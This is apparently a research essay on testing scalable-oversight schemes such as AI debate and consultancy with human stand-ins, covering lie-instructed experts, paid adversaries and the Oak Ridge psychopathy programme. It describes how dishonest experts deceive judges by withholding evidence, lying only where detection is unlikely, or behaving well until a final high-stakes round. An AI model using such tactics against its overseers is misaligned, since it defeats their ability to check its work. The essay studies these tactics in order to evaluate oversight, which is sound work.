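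Ought's next experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues, 2020), was simpler and produced quantitative results. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then defended the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a different expert added quotations to undermine them. Each judge saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step passed.

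| What judges had to go on | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 69% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

The method accepted only one false claim in 25, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. Rejecting every claim would have been right about 51% of the time. The researchers also chose the pass marks after seeing the data, and with another reasonable choice the accuracy in the bottom row fell to 59%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read, even when it was false.

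Saunders and colleagues warned that untrained experts might be worse at supporting false claims than true ones. If so, the method succeeded partly because the experts were bad at lying. The experts were Ought's own staff, who also chose which claims to defend, so they may have picked falsehoods that were unusually easy or hard to support.

### Debaters who lie for sport

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people took turns as experts and judges. Twelve were students from New York University's debating team, who were used to arguing for whichever side they were given. The others were six members of the research team and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument.

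Each question was about a science-fiction story that the experts could read and the judge couldn't. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, and the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong after skimming the story for 45 seconds. The judge saw one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Because the stories were fiction, judges had almost no basis for choosing at the start, and in 91% of debates their initial confidence in either answer was within five points of 50%.

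In a debate, two experts defended opposing answers. Each could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software checked against the story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. In consultancy, the comparison method, a single expert had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend and could write twice as much per turn.

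Judges gave a probability for each answer, and their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had put on the right one. A judge who put 90% on the right answer scored −0.15, one who put 90% on the wrong answer scored −3.3, and one who put 50% on each scored −1. Each extra round lowered the judge's score by 0.05. An expert's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge finally put on that expert's answer, so a liar had the same incentive to persuade as an honest expert. Everyone was paid by the hour, and the scores counted only towards leaderboards.

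The researchers knew that liars often took longer to write, so in debates the judge saw neither expert's speech until both were ready. A consultancy has only one expert, so a slow reply could still have made the judge suspicious. If it did, a liar who wrote as quickly as an honest expert would have done better than the students did.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sessions | 154 | 96 |
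| Judges chose the right answer | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Judges' average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

The ten-point difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and remained so after the researchers allowed for differences between judges. But with this many sessions, the true difference could plausibly be anything from zero to about 20 points. The researchers also added consultancy only in June, four months after the debates began, so assignment to debate or consultancy wasn't cleanly random. Judges learned so little from each round of a consultancy that, with the penalty for extra rounds, the average judge would have scored better by answering 50% immediately.

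Dishonest consultants deceived the judge only 40% of the time. They couldn't stay silent and win half the time by making the judge guess, because an honest consultant has every reason to talk, so silence would give them away. They had to act like honest experts, so they quoted the story and answered questions but left out whatever proved them wrong. In feedback sessions, judges learned to ask for passages from parts of the story that the consultant hadn't mentioned. Liars learned to seem cooperative and to say that the story contained no evidence for the other answer. The participants had much less practice at consultancy than at debate, so both liars and judges might have improved with more time.

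Judges also made different mistakes in consultancy and debate. In about half of the 25 consultancies they got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence out of a liar. In 11 of the 24 debates they got wrong, the honest expert had missed a good argument or quotation, and in six the judge had stopped after one round, before either expert could reply to the other. Michael and colleagues expect stronger experts to worsen the consultancy problem and reduce the debate problem, though stronger liars would also be harder for honest debaters to beat. They acknowledge that some dishonest strategy might defeat debate altogether, and that their liars may have failed to find it or given up too soon. They saw few of the overlong arguments that had troubled the OpenAI team, perhaps because a quotation from a story is easier to check than a physics argument.

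### Other trials with human judges

Two earlier experiments on the same collection of stories found no benefit from debate. In those, judges could skim the story themselves, and the debates lasted only one or two turns. Michael and colleagues suspect that the judges needed the experts less, and that the experts had less reason to be careful because they hardly had to defend what they said.

More recent trials have mostly used AI systems as the experts and kept people as the judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, also used hidden texts. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, again a gap of ten points. Khan and colleagues point out that when a consultant offers no evidence for the other side, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. With GPT-4 as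 the expert, Michael and colleagues had found no clear difference between the two methods, partly because GPT-4 was a poor liar.

In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge hears both sides and the experts answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the effects of these two differences using double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither expert sees the other's. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy must come from the experts' replies. This is a component study like those in psychotherapy, but both the experts and the judges were AI models.

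*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instead compared human judges' beliefs before a debate with their answers afterwards. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). This comparison accounts for what the judges already knew, but it can't separate the effect of the arguments from any improvement that came from simply considering the question again. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics. Accuracy there rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this result is no evidence of a benefit.

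### How many of the experts are lying?

The New York consultancies contained far more liars than most offices do, and the comparison with debate depends heavily on that. If exactly half of the consultants were dishonest, and judges saw through 60% of them, then judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest consultants, because the average of 88% and 60% is the reported 74%. Let *d* be the share of consultants who are dishonest. Then:

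accuracy of consultancy = 88% × (1 − *d*) + 60% × *d* = 88% − 28% × *d*

Debate's 84% accuracy doesn't depend on *d*, the share of consultants who are dishonest, because every debate has one expert defending each answer. Consultancy's accuracy, 88 − 28*d*, equals 84 when *d* = 1/7, so consultancy would have beaten debate if fewer than one consultant in seven had been dishonest.

If the researchers had asked the same students to help the judge, as most employers would, consultancy would have scored about 88%, and debate would have looked like more work for a slightly worse result. That would have been a false pass, because the judges' success would have depended on the consultants' honesty, and anyone who chose to lie could still have deceived them.

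The one-in-seven figure is a rough estimate. The 88% is based on about six mistakes in about 48 honest consultancies. If debate's true accuracy were 80%, the two methods would be equally accurate when two in seven consultants were dishonest. If it were 88%, consultancy could at best match debate, even if every consultant were honest.

The formula also assumes that judges trust consultants exactly as much as they did in the trial. Those judges knew that each consultant had a 50% chance of lying, and they were suspicious enough to reject about 12% of the honest ones. A judge who knew that liars were rare would probably be less suspicious. At the extreme, a judge could believe every consultant and would then be right whenever the consultant was honest.

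| Share of dishonest consultants | Accuracy if judges are as suspicious as in the trial | Accuracy if judges believe everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 100% |
| 5% | 87% | 95% |
| 10% | 85% | 90% |
| One in seven | 84% | 86% |
| 25% | 81% | 75% |
| 50% | 74% | 50% |
| All | 60% | 0% |

When fewer than one consultant in six is dishonest, these judges would make fewer mistakes by ignoring their suspicions, because acting on them leads judges to reject more honest consultants than liars. Trusting every consultant matches debate's 84% accuracy when 16% of consultants lie, so allowing for a change in trust moves the break-even point only slightly. With one liar in a hundred, a judge who trusts every consultant is right 99% of the time but never catches a lie, so this accuracy isn't evidence of oversight.

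Judges vary widely in how trusting they are. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that the AI judge in Khan's study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. People may also be too trusting of an expert who is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged claims with help from an AI system that they knew was usually but not always correct, and it concludes that giving such judges meaningful help is difficult.

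### Is half too many?

Several researchers have objected to consultants who lie half the time. In *Open consultancy*, a 2024 post, Fabien Roger argues that the usual form of consultancy is too easy for debate to beat, and proposes letting the expert choose which answer to defend. Roger's expert is an AI system in training, rewarded for convincing the judge. If the truth is easier to argue for, even a hostile system will get more reward by defending it, so training will push the system to do so.

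One of the researchers behind the New York trial replied that they had never meant anyone to use consultancy with a 50% chance of a lie in practice. They wanted to measure how much useful information a judge gets from each method. If an expert is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to the expert without any supervision, which makes differences between methods of supervision hard to detect. Starting both methods at 50% avoids this problem. Michael and colleagues also chose 50% because they designed consultancy as a worst case of today's usual training, in which people rate an AI system's answers and the system learns to produce whatever they rate highly, true or not.

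Another commenter on Roger's post challenged its main assumption, that the truth is more convincing even when the judge hears only one side. Someone who isn't a mathematician could find an argument that the square root of 3 is rational just as convincing as an argument that it is irrational. Either might persuade them on its own, and they could tell which was sound only by comparing the two. If so, a hostile expert can lie without being any less convincing. Roger accepted that debate would probably work better with very capable systems, but thought that experiments would have to show when the difference begins to matter.

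In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried this with AI models as both experts and judges. They too call the 50% version a weak baseline. When they assigned the answers, debate beat consultancy on every type of task. They then tested *open consultancy*, where the expert defends the answer it chooses, and *open debate*, where it does the same against an opponent. The expert chose wrongly on 12% of questions about a text that the judge couldn't see, 16% of other written questions, and 29% of questions with images.

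On the hidden texts, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other questions, the two methods were about equal for the strongest judge, and weaker judges still did better with open consultancy. The result for hidden texts fits the one-in-seven estimate, but the result for images doesn't, because 29% of the answers were wrong and debate should therefore have been clearly ahead. There is little reason to expect a match, because the judges weren't people and the experts' wrong answers were honest mistakes on hard questions, whereas a coin flip determined when the students had to lie.

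The most important difference between open consultancy and open debate also did not show up in overall accuracy. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe the expert when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they recognized far more often when it was wrong, but believed it somewhat less often when it was right. Because the expert was usually right, the small loss on many questions cancelled out the large gain on a few.

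For this reason, neither 50% nor any other share of liars is right for every trial. A firm that wants to know how often its advice will be correct needs a realistic share. A tester who wants to know whether a scheme would restrain an agent without our values needs the accuracy with dishonest experts alone, as in the column for opposed participants in a factorial design. A trial can serve both purposes by reporting accuracy separately for honest and dishonest experts, since readers can then combine the two figures using whatever share of liars they think likely. However, enough consultants have to lie for the figure for dishonest experts to be reliable. If only 5% of the 96 consultants in New York had lied, that figure would have rested on about five sessions.

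Even a reliable figure for how often dishonest experts deceive judges is an average over questions that the experimenter picked. The students had to lie about whatever story they were given, including stories that offered hardly any support for the wrong answer. A person or system that chose when to lie could stay honest about those stories and lie only where the judge was unlikely to find out. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse against wrong answers the AI expert had chosen for itself than against wrong answers it had been assigned, probably because the expert's own errors fell on harder questions. This is a hint that a consultant who chose to lie only on such questions might deceive judges much more than 40% of the time.

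## Can people be given goals truly opposed to the tester's?

The students who lied in the New York debates did so because the researchers asked them to. An instructed adversary tries to fool the judge but still cooperates with the tester, and usually follows the tester's rules about how to lie. In one set of instructions from Columbia University, volunteers write true answers to questions about their lives, then invent false answers to the ones the form specifies. They must lie about "these questions only", and they have guidelines to check while making up the lies.

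Geven, Ben‐Shakhar and colleagues (2018), in *Memory‐Based Deception Detection*, point out that people who cheat because an experimenter told them to are being obedient. They have no reason to feel guilty and little to fear if caught. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) notes that such lies may differ in kind from lies nobody has approved, and that the people instructed to lie have little experience of deception.

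### The good subject

Volunteers will do a great deal for an experimenter. Orne (1962) reports in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* that acquaintances asked to do five push-ups as a favour typically replied "Why?", while others given the same request after agreeing to take part in a short experiment typically replied "Where?"

Orne, who studied hypnosis, wanted a task so pointless that people who weren't hypnotised would soon refuse to do it. His team gave volunteers about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to a sheet, took away their watches and told them to keep working. After five and a half hours the experimenter gave up. In a second version, a card told the volunteers to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. They carried on for hours, and said later that they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar.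 These were informal trials with only three or four people in each group, but Orne never found a task that volunteers would refuse.

He thought volunteers also want the study to succeed, so they look for its purpose and try to behave in a way that supports it, mostly without realising. He called the cues that reveal the purpose *demand characteristics*. They include campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the laboratory and the procedure. If the cues are too obvious, volunteers may lean the other way to try to be honest.

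In one experiment, Orne's team left people alone for four hours in a comfortable, well-lit room with iced water and a sandwich. One group had signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button. The other group had no button and believed they were the control group in a study of sensory deprivation. On 13 of 14 measures, the first group showed more of the effects researchers usually attribute to sensory deprivation, though neither group had undergone any.

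In a trial of the reporting rule, a volunteer who gets a form for listing her mistakes can easily guess that the tester hopes she will fill it in. She may then report her mistakes to help the tester, and the rule could pass for that reason. If she is told to play a dishonest clerk, she hides mistakes to help the tester instead, and probably hides about as many as she thinks the part requires.

Orne believed that no experiment on people could be free of demand characteristics, the cues that suggest to volunteers what the experiment is for, but that researchers could estimate their effect. One method is to describe the experiment to similar people who won't take part, then ask what they think it is for and how they would behave. If their answers match what the real volunteers did, the cues alone might explain the result. Questioning the real volunteers afterwards is less reliable, because neither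 the experimenter nor the volunteers themselves want to discover that the volunteers guessed its purpose.

### Lies with and without permission

Some psychologists have argued that laboratory lies are too trivial for us to learn much from them about serious lies. They argue that guilt and fear of discovery show in a liar's face and voice, so serious lies should be easier to detect. If they are right, instructed adversaries are harder to catch than people who lie for their own reasons.

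Psychologists call a lie *sanctioned* if the experimenter asked for it and *unsanctioned* if the participant chose to tell it. Feeley and deTurck (1998), in *The behavioral correlates of sanctioned and unsanctioned deceptive communication*, compared the two with 93 students who had to unscramble anagrams. An accomplice got some of the students to look at the answers. The experimenter then asked some of these cheaters to lie to an interviewer about their high scores, and gave the others no instructions. The unsanctioned liars made fewer speech errors and hesitated less than the sanctioned ones, although they also looked at the interviewer less. If this is typical, a trial with instructed liars could overstate how well a judge would detect lies that people chose to tell.

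In an earlier experiment, reported in *Exploring sanctioned and unsanctioned lies in interpersonal deception* (1996), interviewers noticed no difference between the two kinds of lie. The paper concluded that sanctioned lies were suitable for research. But the interviewers noticed no difference between liars and truth-tellers either, so they might well have missed one between the two kinds of liar.

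The largest body of evidence is in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014), which pooled 144 groups of people making 26,866 true or false statements. It measured how well a statistical model could pick out the lies from several cues, such as what people said and how they sounded, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The score was 0.54 for people with no special reason to succeed and 0.55 for people with a strong one. The strongly motivated liars had lied of their own accord, mostly to cover up a crime. Hartwig and Bond suggest that honest suspects in police interviews are frightened too, which leaves the gap between liars and truth-tellers about the same. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) likewise found that people look deceptive when they badly want to be believed.

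Only 16 of the 144 groups were strongly motivated, and serious lies may produce different cues from other lies even if both are equally easy to detect overall. Still, the evidence gives little support to the idea that real liars are easier to detect than pretend liars.

Researchers can also let participants decide whether to cheat, as Timothy Levine's team did in experiments published in 2014. According to Jarrett (2014), 33 students took a difficult quiz for cash, each with a partner secretly working for the researchers. The experimenter left the room, which gave them a chance to look at the answers. Medical Xpress (2014) reports that 12% cheated in this first experiment and 44.9% in a second, and that active questioning detected deception with 97.8% accuracy. People who only watch and listen are right about 54% of the time.

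However, Levine's team had changed two things. The cheats had chosen to cheat, and the questioners could press them. In the first experiment, only about four people cheated, so a questioner who believed everyone would have been right 88% of the time. If the questioning worked partly by getting cheats to confess, it may have relied on guilt or fear that another kind of agent would not feel.

Geven and colleagues made the comparison more directly. They gave students an online quiz of ten questions, with extra course credit for getting all ten right. The last two were so obscure that hardly anyone could answer them without looking them up. The researchers told some students to cheat and gave the others only the opportunity. Of 237 students in the second group whose behaviour was clear, 175 cheated, or 74%.

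Each student then saw a series of possible answers on a screen and had to deny recognising the correct ones. People tend to be slower to deny something they know. For the two obscure questions, the delay averaged 24 milliseconds among students who had cheated on instruction, 21 among those who had cheated unprompted and 2 among those who hadn't cheated. The difference between the two groups of cheaters wasn't statistically significant. But the researchers had told all the students to hide what they knew, and offered them credit for doing it. So the experiment compared sanctioned with unsanctioned cheating, but the researchers had sanctioned all the lying that followed.

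All these studies are about how lies look or how long they take, which matters less when a judge reads typed arguments. They don't show whether people search as hard for a way to deceive when the goal is someone else's. An instructed liar's lack of guilt may be an advantage in a human trial, since an AI system might feel none either. The more serious weakness is that the liar's only reason to want the deception to succeed is a wish to do what the tester asked.

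### Paying for a different goal

Economists can give participants a goal of their own through a method that Vernon Smith called *induced value* in a 1976 paper. For example, in a market for worthless tokens, the experimenter promises to pay a buyer $3 for a token, and the buyer keeps the difference between that and the price they paid. A buyer who gets a token for $2.40 makes 60 cents, and so has a real reason to bargain. *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (Smith, 1980) answers the objection that this is artificial by arguing that shares and banknotes also have value only because of what their holders can claim with them.

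Smith set out the conditions for this to work in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982). Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides, summarises them. Four concern the experiment itself, and each could weaken a different part of the default alignment that volunteers bring:

| Condition | What it requires | What it could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsatiation | People always prefer more of the reward to less | Being content with a modest gain |
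| Saliency | The reward depends on what people do, in a way they understand | Behaving well because it costs nothing, or out of confusion |
| Dominance | The reward outweighs effort, boredom and other personal costs | Scruples, and the wish to please the tester |
| Privacy | People know only their own payoffs | Sympathy, fairness and envy |

A fee for turning up fails the second condition because people get it whatever they do. The New York debaters' hourly pay failed it too, which left the leaderboard as their reward for deceiving a judge. Smith accepts that people can value winning for its own sake, and says this does no harm if it pushes them in the same direction as money would. He also thinks asking people to act *as if* they were earning profits can be informative, but that the results are more likely to vary with the experimenter, the group and the difficulty of the task. This is a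 fair criticism of using instructed adversaries who are not paid by results.

Smith designed the method mainly for markets, where taking a profit breaks no moral rule. Nonsatiation is only the assumption that people will take more money when their options are otherwise the same, and lying differs from telling the truth in more than the payoff. Privacy makes it harder to be kind to other participants, but many people in the die-roll experiments stayed honest even though a lie would have had no obvious victim. Overcoming a scruple therefore depends almost entirely on dominance.

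### A price on hidden mistakes

To apply this to the reporting rule, a tester could have each volunteer copy details from invoices onto paper, privately check the work against an answer sheet, seal the paper in an envelope and report the number of mistakes. The volunteer starts with a $40 bonus and loses $5 for each mistake reported. The tester then shreds every envelope unopened. A volunteer who has made four mistakes earns $20 by reporting them all and $40 by reporting none.

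A rule that merely asks people to report their mistakes doesn't change these payments, so a volunteer who wanted only money would report nothing. Under a different rule, the tester could open six envelopes in ten, chosen at random after the reports are in, and cancel the whole bonus of anyone found to have hidden a mistake. Hiding all four would then be worth $16 on average (0.4 × $40), less than the $20 for reporting them. A selfish volunteer who understood this, and didn't enjoy gambling, would report the mistakes. The trial could therefore distinguish a rule that relies on conscience from one that gives selfish people a reason to comply, as long as the volunteers really are acting selfishly.

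To find out whether the payments give volunteers goals opposed to the tester's, the tester should first offer them with no reporting rule and no audits. A second group processes the same invoices but hands in its papers, so the tester can count how many mistakes people usually make. Suppose that group averages four mistakes. If the volunteers whose papers are sealed in envelopes report almost none, the payment has probably outweighed their scruples. If they report two on average, they are still revealing about half of their mistakes at their own expense, and some of them are honest enough that almost any reporting rule would seem to work on them.

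Raising the bonus may not help, since larger prizes hardly changed how honest people were in the studies that Abeler and colleagues pooled. The circumstances may matter more. Geven and colleagues made cheating easy by letting students do the quiz at home, asking for personal details only afterwards, putting the hardest questions last and making everyone wait ten minutes before moving on. The cheating rate was 74%, compared with 12% in Levine's first experiment, though the two studies differed in many other ways.

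Testers can also tell volunteers openly that hiding mistakes is allowed, as bluffing is in poker. Most of the Zurich students who could choose a sum took the maximum, so permission seems to remove many of people's scruples. It also makes the lie a sanctioned one again, but the volunteer now has money to gain as well as instructions to follow. A tester who wants a close match to an agent without guilt should probably use both permission and payment.

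The payment can also reveal who is lying. Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, devised an incentive that predicted who would lie. Judges who knew about it could tell lies from truths almost perfectly, even though the speakers' behaviour didn't make the lies obvious. This is encouraging for a tester who wants to know whether payment can make people lie, but it means that a judge in a human trial mustn't know what each volunteer stands to gain. Otherwise the judge may succeed by using the payments, and the tester will wrongly credit the scheme.

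Even with these precautions, a tester has to assume the payment was large enough. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, lists "adequate" payoffs among the background assumptions in an experiment's design. If paid volunteers report their mistakes under a new rule, either the rule works on selfish people or the payment never made these people selfish. The tester can judge which is more likely only from the earlier trial with no rule.

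### What payment leaves unchanged

Research ethics limits how much participants in an experiment can gain or lose. Kelman (1982), in *Ethical Issues in Different Social Science Methods*, notes that experiments have caused concern by misleading participants about their purpose or putting them under stress. A tester can cancel a bonus but can't threaten to ruin someone or send them to prison. This is one reason the most strongly motivated lies in Hartwig and Bond's collection came from real life, mainly criminal investigations.

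Paid volunteers are also limited to human abilities. They can't read a thousand old invoices in a minute or compare notes with copies of themselves. Some won't lie for any amount a tester can afford to pay.

The new goal is also narrow and short-lived. A volunteer wants the bonus only until the session ends, and has no reason to spend months earning the tester's trust to betray it later. A tester could imitate this on a small scale by running ten rounds, auditing less after each clean one and making the last round worth far more than the others. A volunteer who wanted only money might then behave perfectly for nine rounds and cheat in the last. But the tester would already have thought of this plan and decided how much it would pay.

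The payment gives volunteers a reason to beat the scheme, but hardly any of them would consider attacking the laboratory. The volunteer with four mistakes could earn more by stealing the envelope, bribing the assistant or altering the payment records, though most people who thought of this would regard it as a crime, not as part of the game. The tester could invite such attacks, but would have to say which ones were allowed, so the volunteers would again be following rules. These experiments therefore provide very little evidence about whether an agent would leave the laboratory's own safeguards alone.

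### Why an imperfect adversary still helps

The reply to all this is that an adversary doesn't have to be perfect to catch bad schemes. Take the invented pass rates used earlier, and suppose the payment works on only some volunteers, who then behave just like agents without our values, while the rest behave as they always would:

| Share of volunteers on whom the payment works | Pass rate, robust scheme | Pass rate, value-dependent scheme | Likelihood ratio of one pass |
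|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% | 1.0 |
| 25% | 96% | 78.5% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 94% | 59% | 1.6 |
| 75% | 92% | 39.5% | 2.3 |
| All | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |

If the payment works on half of the volunteers, a single pass is only 1.6 times as likely with a robust scheme as with a value-dependent one, but these ratios multiply across volunteers if their results are independent. Suppose the tester recruits 20 people and approves the scheme if at least 17 of them pass. With unpaid, well-meaning volunteers, the tester would approve a value-dependent scheme more than 99.9% of the time. With the half-effective payment, the tester would approve a value-dependent scheme about 1% of the time and a robust scheme about 97% of the time.

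This is a strong reason to use paid adversaries, but the figures depend on every volunteer who really wants to beat the scheme being as good at it as the agent the tester is worried about. If the scheme has a loophole that takes a month to find, all 20 volunteers may miss it in an afternoon, however much they want the money. Their results would then not be independent, so recruiting another 20 for another afternoon would add very little evidence.

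## Do methods that reform most people work on people without empathy?

Paying volunteers gives them a temporary goal but doesn't change their conscience. To test the effect of conscience, a tester has to find people who already differ in how much they feel for others and compare how the same scheme affects them. Prisons and secure hospitals do something like this when they put a mixed group of offenders through one treatment programme. Like an overseer, they want good behaviour to continue when nobody is watching.

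### What the checklist measures

*Psychopathy* is a cluster of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, deceitfulness and difficulty forming close bonds. Larsen (2019), in *Psychopathy Treatment and the Stigma of Yesterday's Research*, cites estimates that about 1% of the general population and perhaps 30% of prisoners have it. Since so few people are in prison, most people with psychopathy must live outside prison.

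Researchers usually measure psychopathy with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a list of 20 traits. An assessor reads a person's records, interviews them, and scores each trait 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum total of 40. Clinicians generally set the threshold between 25 and 30, though they treat psychopathy as a matter of degree.

A high score doesn't directly show that someone lacks empathy. Lack of empathy is part of a single item, worth two points at most. Only eight of the 20 items concern emotions and dealings with others, while most of the rest cover things like impulsiveness, early behaviour problems and criminal history. In principle, someone could score 24 with no points on those eight. Larsen also warns that the checklist picks out people who resemble one another, but this doesn't prove that the resemblance has one underlying cause. High and low scorers therefore differ on average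 in empathy, but also in many other ways.

### The unit at Oak Ridge

The best-known comparison comes from Oak Ridge, a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. In 1965 its superintendent hired a psychiatrist, Elliott Barker, to set up a *therapeutic community*, in which patients share decisions and take responsibility for one another's treatment. Until then, staff had done little more than confine and sedate patients they never expected to release. The superintendent wanted to give these patients a chance of leaving.

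Decades later, 28 former patients sued over what happened there. According to the trial judge's decision, *Barker v. Barker* (Morgan, 2020), the unit had three nurses for 150 patients, so patients acted as each other's therapists. Committees of patients recommended drugs and punishments for the others, and staff gave final approval.

Barker believed that violent patients had lost the ability to communicate openly and would become less violent if they regained it. He had pairs of patients handcuffed together, partly for safety and partly in the hope that they would learn to care for each other. On this theory, the treatment worked by drawing out a patient's concern for other people, so it would help much less with a man who had very little concern for others.

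Barker added methods that no other therapeutic community used. To break down patients' psychological defences, staff gave them LSD, amphetamines and scopolamine, a drug that can cause delirium. Groups of naked men spent up to 11 days locked in a small, windowless, constantly lit room, where they drank liquid food through straws in the wall. Patients who disrupted the programme had to sit almost motionless on a hard floor for about four hours at a time, until they had behaved perfectly for 14 days in a row.

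Patients also had a strong reason to look as if they were improving. Gary Maier, the psychiatrist who ran the unit after Barker, accepted that those who refused to take part could expect to stay much longer. A lawyer asked one former patient whether he had understood LSD to be a cure for psychopathy. "It was a cure to get me out of the hospital," he replied.

### Opposite effects

Rice, Harris and Cormier (1992), in *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths*, compared 176 men who had spent at least two years in the unit with 146 untreated men of similar age, criminal history and most recent offence, nearly all of whom had gone to prison. The researchers used old files to score every man on the checklist, then searched police and hospital records for new offences over an average follow-up of more than ten years.

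Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey (2002), in *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients*, give the results:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| **Any new offence** | | |
| Men with psychopathy | 87% | 90% |
| Men without psychopathy | 44% | 58% |
| **A violent offence** | | |
| Men with psychopathy | 77% | 55% |
| Men without psychopathy | 22% | 39% |

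Among men without psychopathy, violent reoffending was 17 percentage points lower in those who were treated than in similar men who were not. Among men with psychopathy, it was 22 points higher in those who were treated.

The average of these two effects depends on the share of the group with psychopathy. That share was about 26% among the treated men, and in a group with the same share, violent reoffending would fall by about seven points overall (0.74 × 17 − 0.26 × 22). An evaluator who reported only the average would have called the programme a modest success. If 44% of the men had psychopathy, the two effects would cancel out, and with a higher share the programme would look harmful. In a group where 1% had psychopathy, as in the general population, the programme would show almost the full 17-point benefit, and the few people it seemed to make worse would hardly affect the average.

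In the invented figures used earlier, a value-dependent scheme had no effect on agents who don't share our values, but the treatment at Oak Ridge appeared to make the men with psychopathy worse.

Rice and colleagues suggested as an explanation that a programme meant to teach empathy and care might give men with psychopathy skills that help them manipulate and exploit others. A man who learns to recognise when someone is lonely or afraid can use that knowledge to comfort or exploit them. But this was speculation, because criminal records show what the men did after release, not what they had learned.

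### How much weight the result can bear

Each group had only about 46 men with psychopathy, so chance could have had a large influence. Based on a rough calculation from the published percentages, the 22-point increase could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 41 points. The evidence is stronger that the two effects differ, since the plausible range for the 39-point difference between them is roughly 17 to 61 points.

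Those ranges account only for chance. The men weren't assigned to the unit at random, and they may have differed from the prisoners in ways that age and criminal history don't capture, such as mental illness. The untreated men were also in prison, so some of the difference could come from what prison did to them. To produce opposite effects by itself, a bias would have to make the treated men look more dangerous in one group and less dangerous in the other.

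Men with psychopathy were in the same unit as the others but were treated differently. Skeem and colleagues note that staff and patients sent them to the disciplinary programme and to seclusion significantly more often. Men who received more of this punishment were also more likely to reoffend. The most violent men may have received the most punishment, or the punishment may have made them more violent. As far as Skeem and colleagues could tell, nobody had checked whether the harmful effect would remain after allowing for the difference in punishment.

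Men with psychopathy may also have had a different role on the unit. A former director agreed at the trial that "nine times out of ten" the patients acting as teachers had psychopathy. Some of these men therefore spent years exercising power over others with very little supervision, which could have taught them things the therapy was not meant to teach.

Cruelty is another possible cause. Larsen quotes Jim Motherall, a former patient who committed further violent offences, as saying that he left in 1976 full of an anger he couldn't control. Anger at mistreatment, rather than a special reaction to lessons in empathy, could explain some of the violence, particularly if men with psychopathy were treated most harshly.

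At trial, Morgan found the two psychiatrists and the province liable, in various combinations, to all 28 patients, and found that the programmes had done lasting harm to 18 of them. He called the programmes a hybrid of treatment and research and held that they had violated the ethical principles that applied. McKiernan (2022), in *Court of Appeal decision ‘monumental victory’ for psychiatric patients*, reports that he awarded between $1,000 and $2.7 million per patient. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's page on the case, *His Majesty the King in Right of Ontario v. Reginald Barker*, the appeal court in 2022 upheld the finding that the defendants had breached their fiduciary duty, the duty to put the patients' interests first. It reversed the findings of assault, upheld those of battery for some patients, and set aside the judgment for one. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further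 appeal in 2023.

The lower reoffending among men without psychopathy does not justify the mistreatment. The mistreatment also limits what we can conclude from the harm among men with psychopathy, because few treatments resemble this one. Rice and colleagues themselves considered it the wrong programme for people with psychopathy.

### Did anyone find the harm again?

Many clinicians nevertheless took the study as proof that therapy makes people with psychopathy worse, and some programmes turned them away. D'Silva, Duggan and McCarthy (2004), in *Does treatment really make psychopaths worse?*, found 24 studies of how people with high checklist scores respond to treatment. Only three had a design that could answer the question, and none of those met the reviewers' standard. They concluded that nobody had established the link between high scores and a poor response. Berg, Smith and colleagues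 (2013) likewise trace the claim of harm mainly to a single study with limited methods.

The closest thing to a second case is a study of 278 men in seven English prisons by Robert Hare, who devised the checklist, and his colleagues. Skeem and colleagues report that total scores made no difference to how well short courses in anger management and social skills worked. But Hare's team found that among men who scored high on the emotional and interpersonal items, 86% of those who had taken a course reoffended, compared with 59% of those who hadn't.

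These are the items closest to empathy, so the result seems to support the explanation from Oak Ridge. But the same pattern appeared with educational and vocational training, and it is hard to see how a vocational course would teach someone to exploit people. Perhaps the men who signed up for courses were already different. The courses didn't help the other prisoners either, so this isn't an example of a method that reforms most people and fails on a few.

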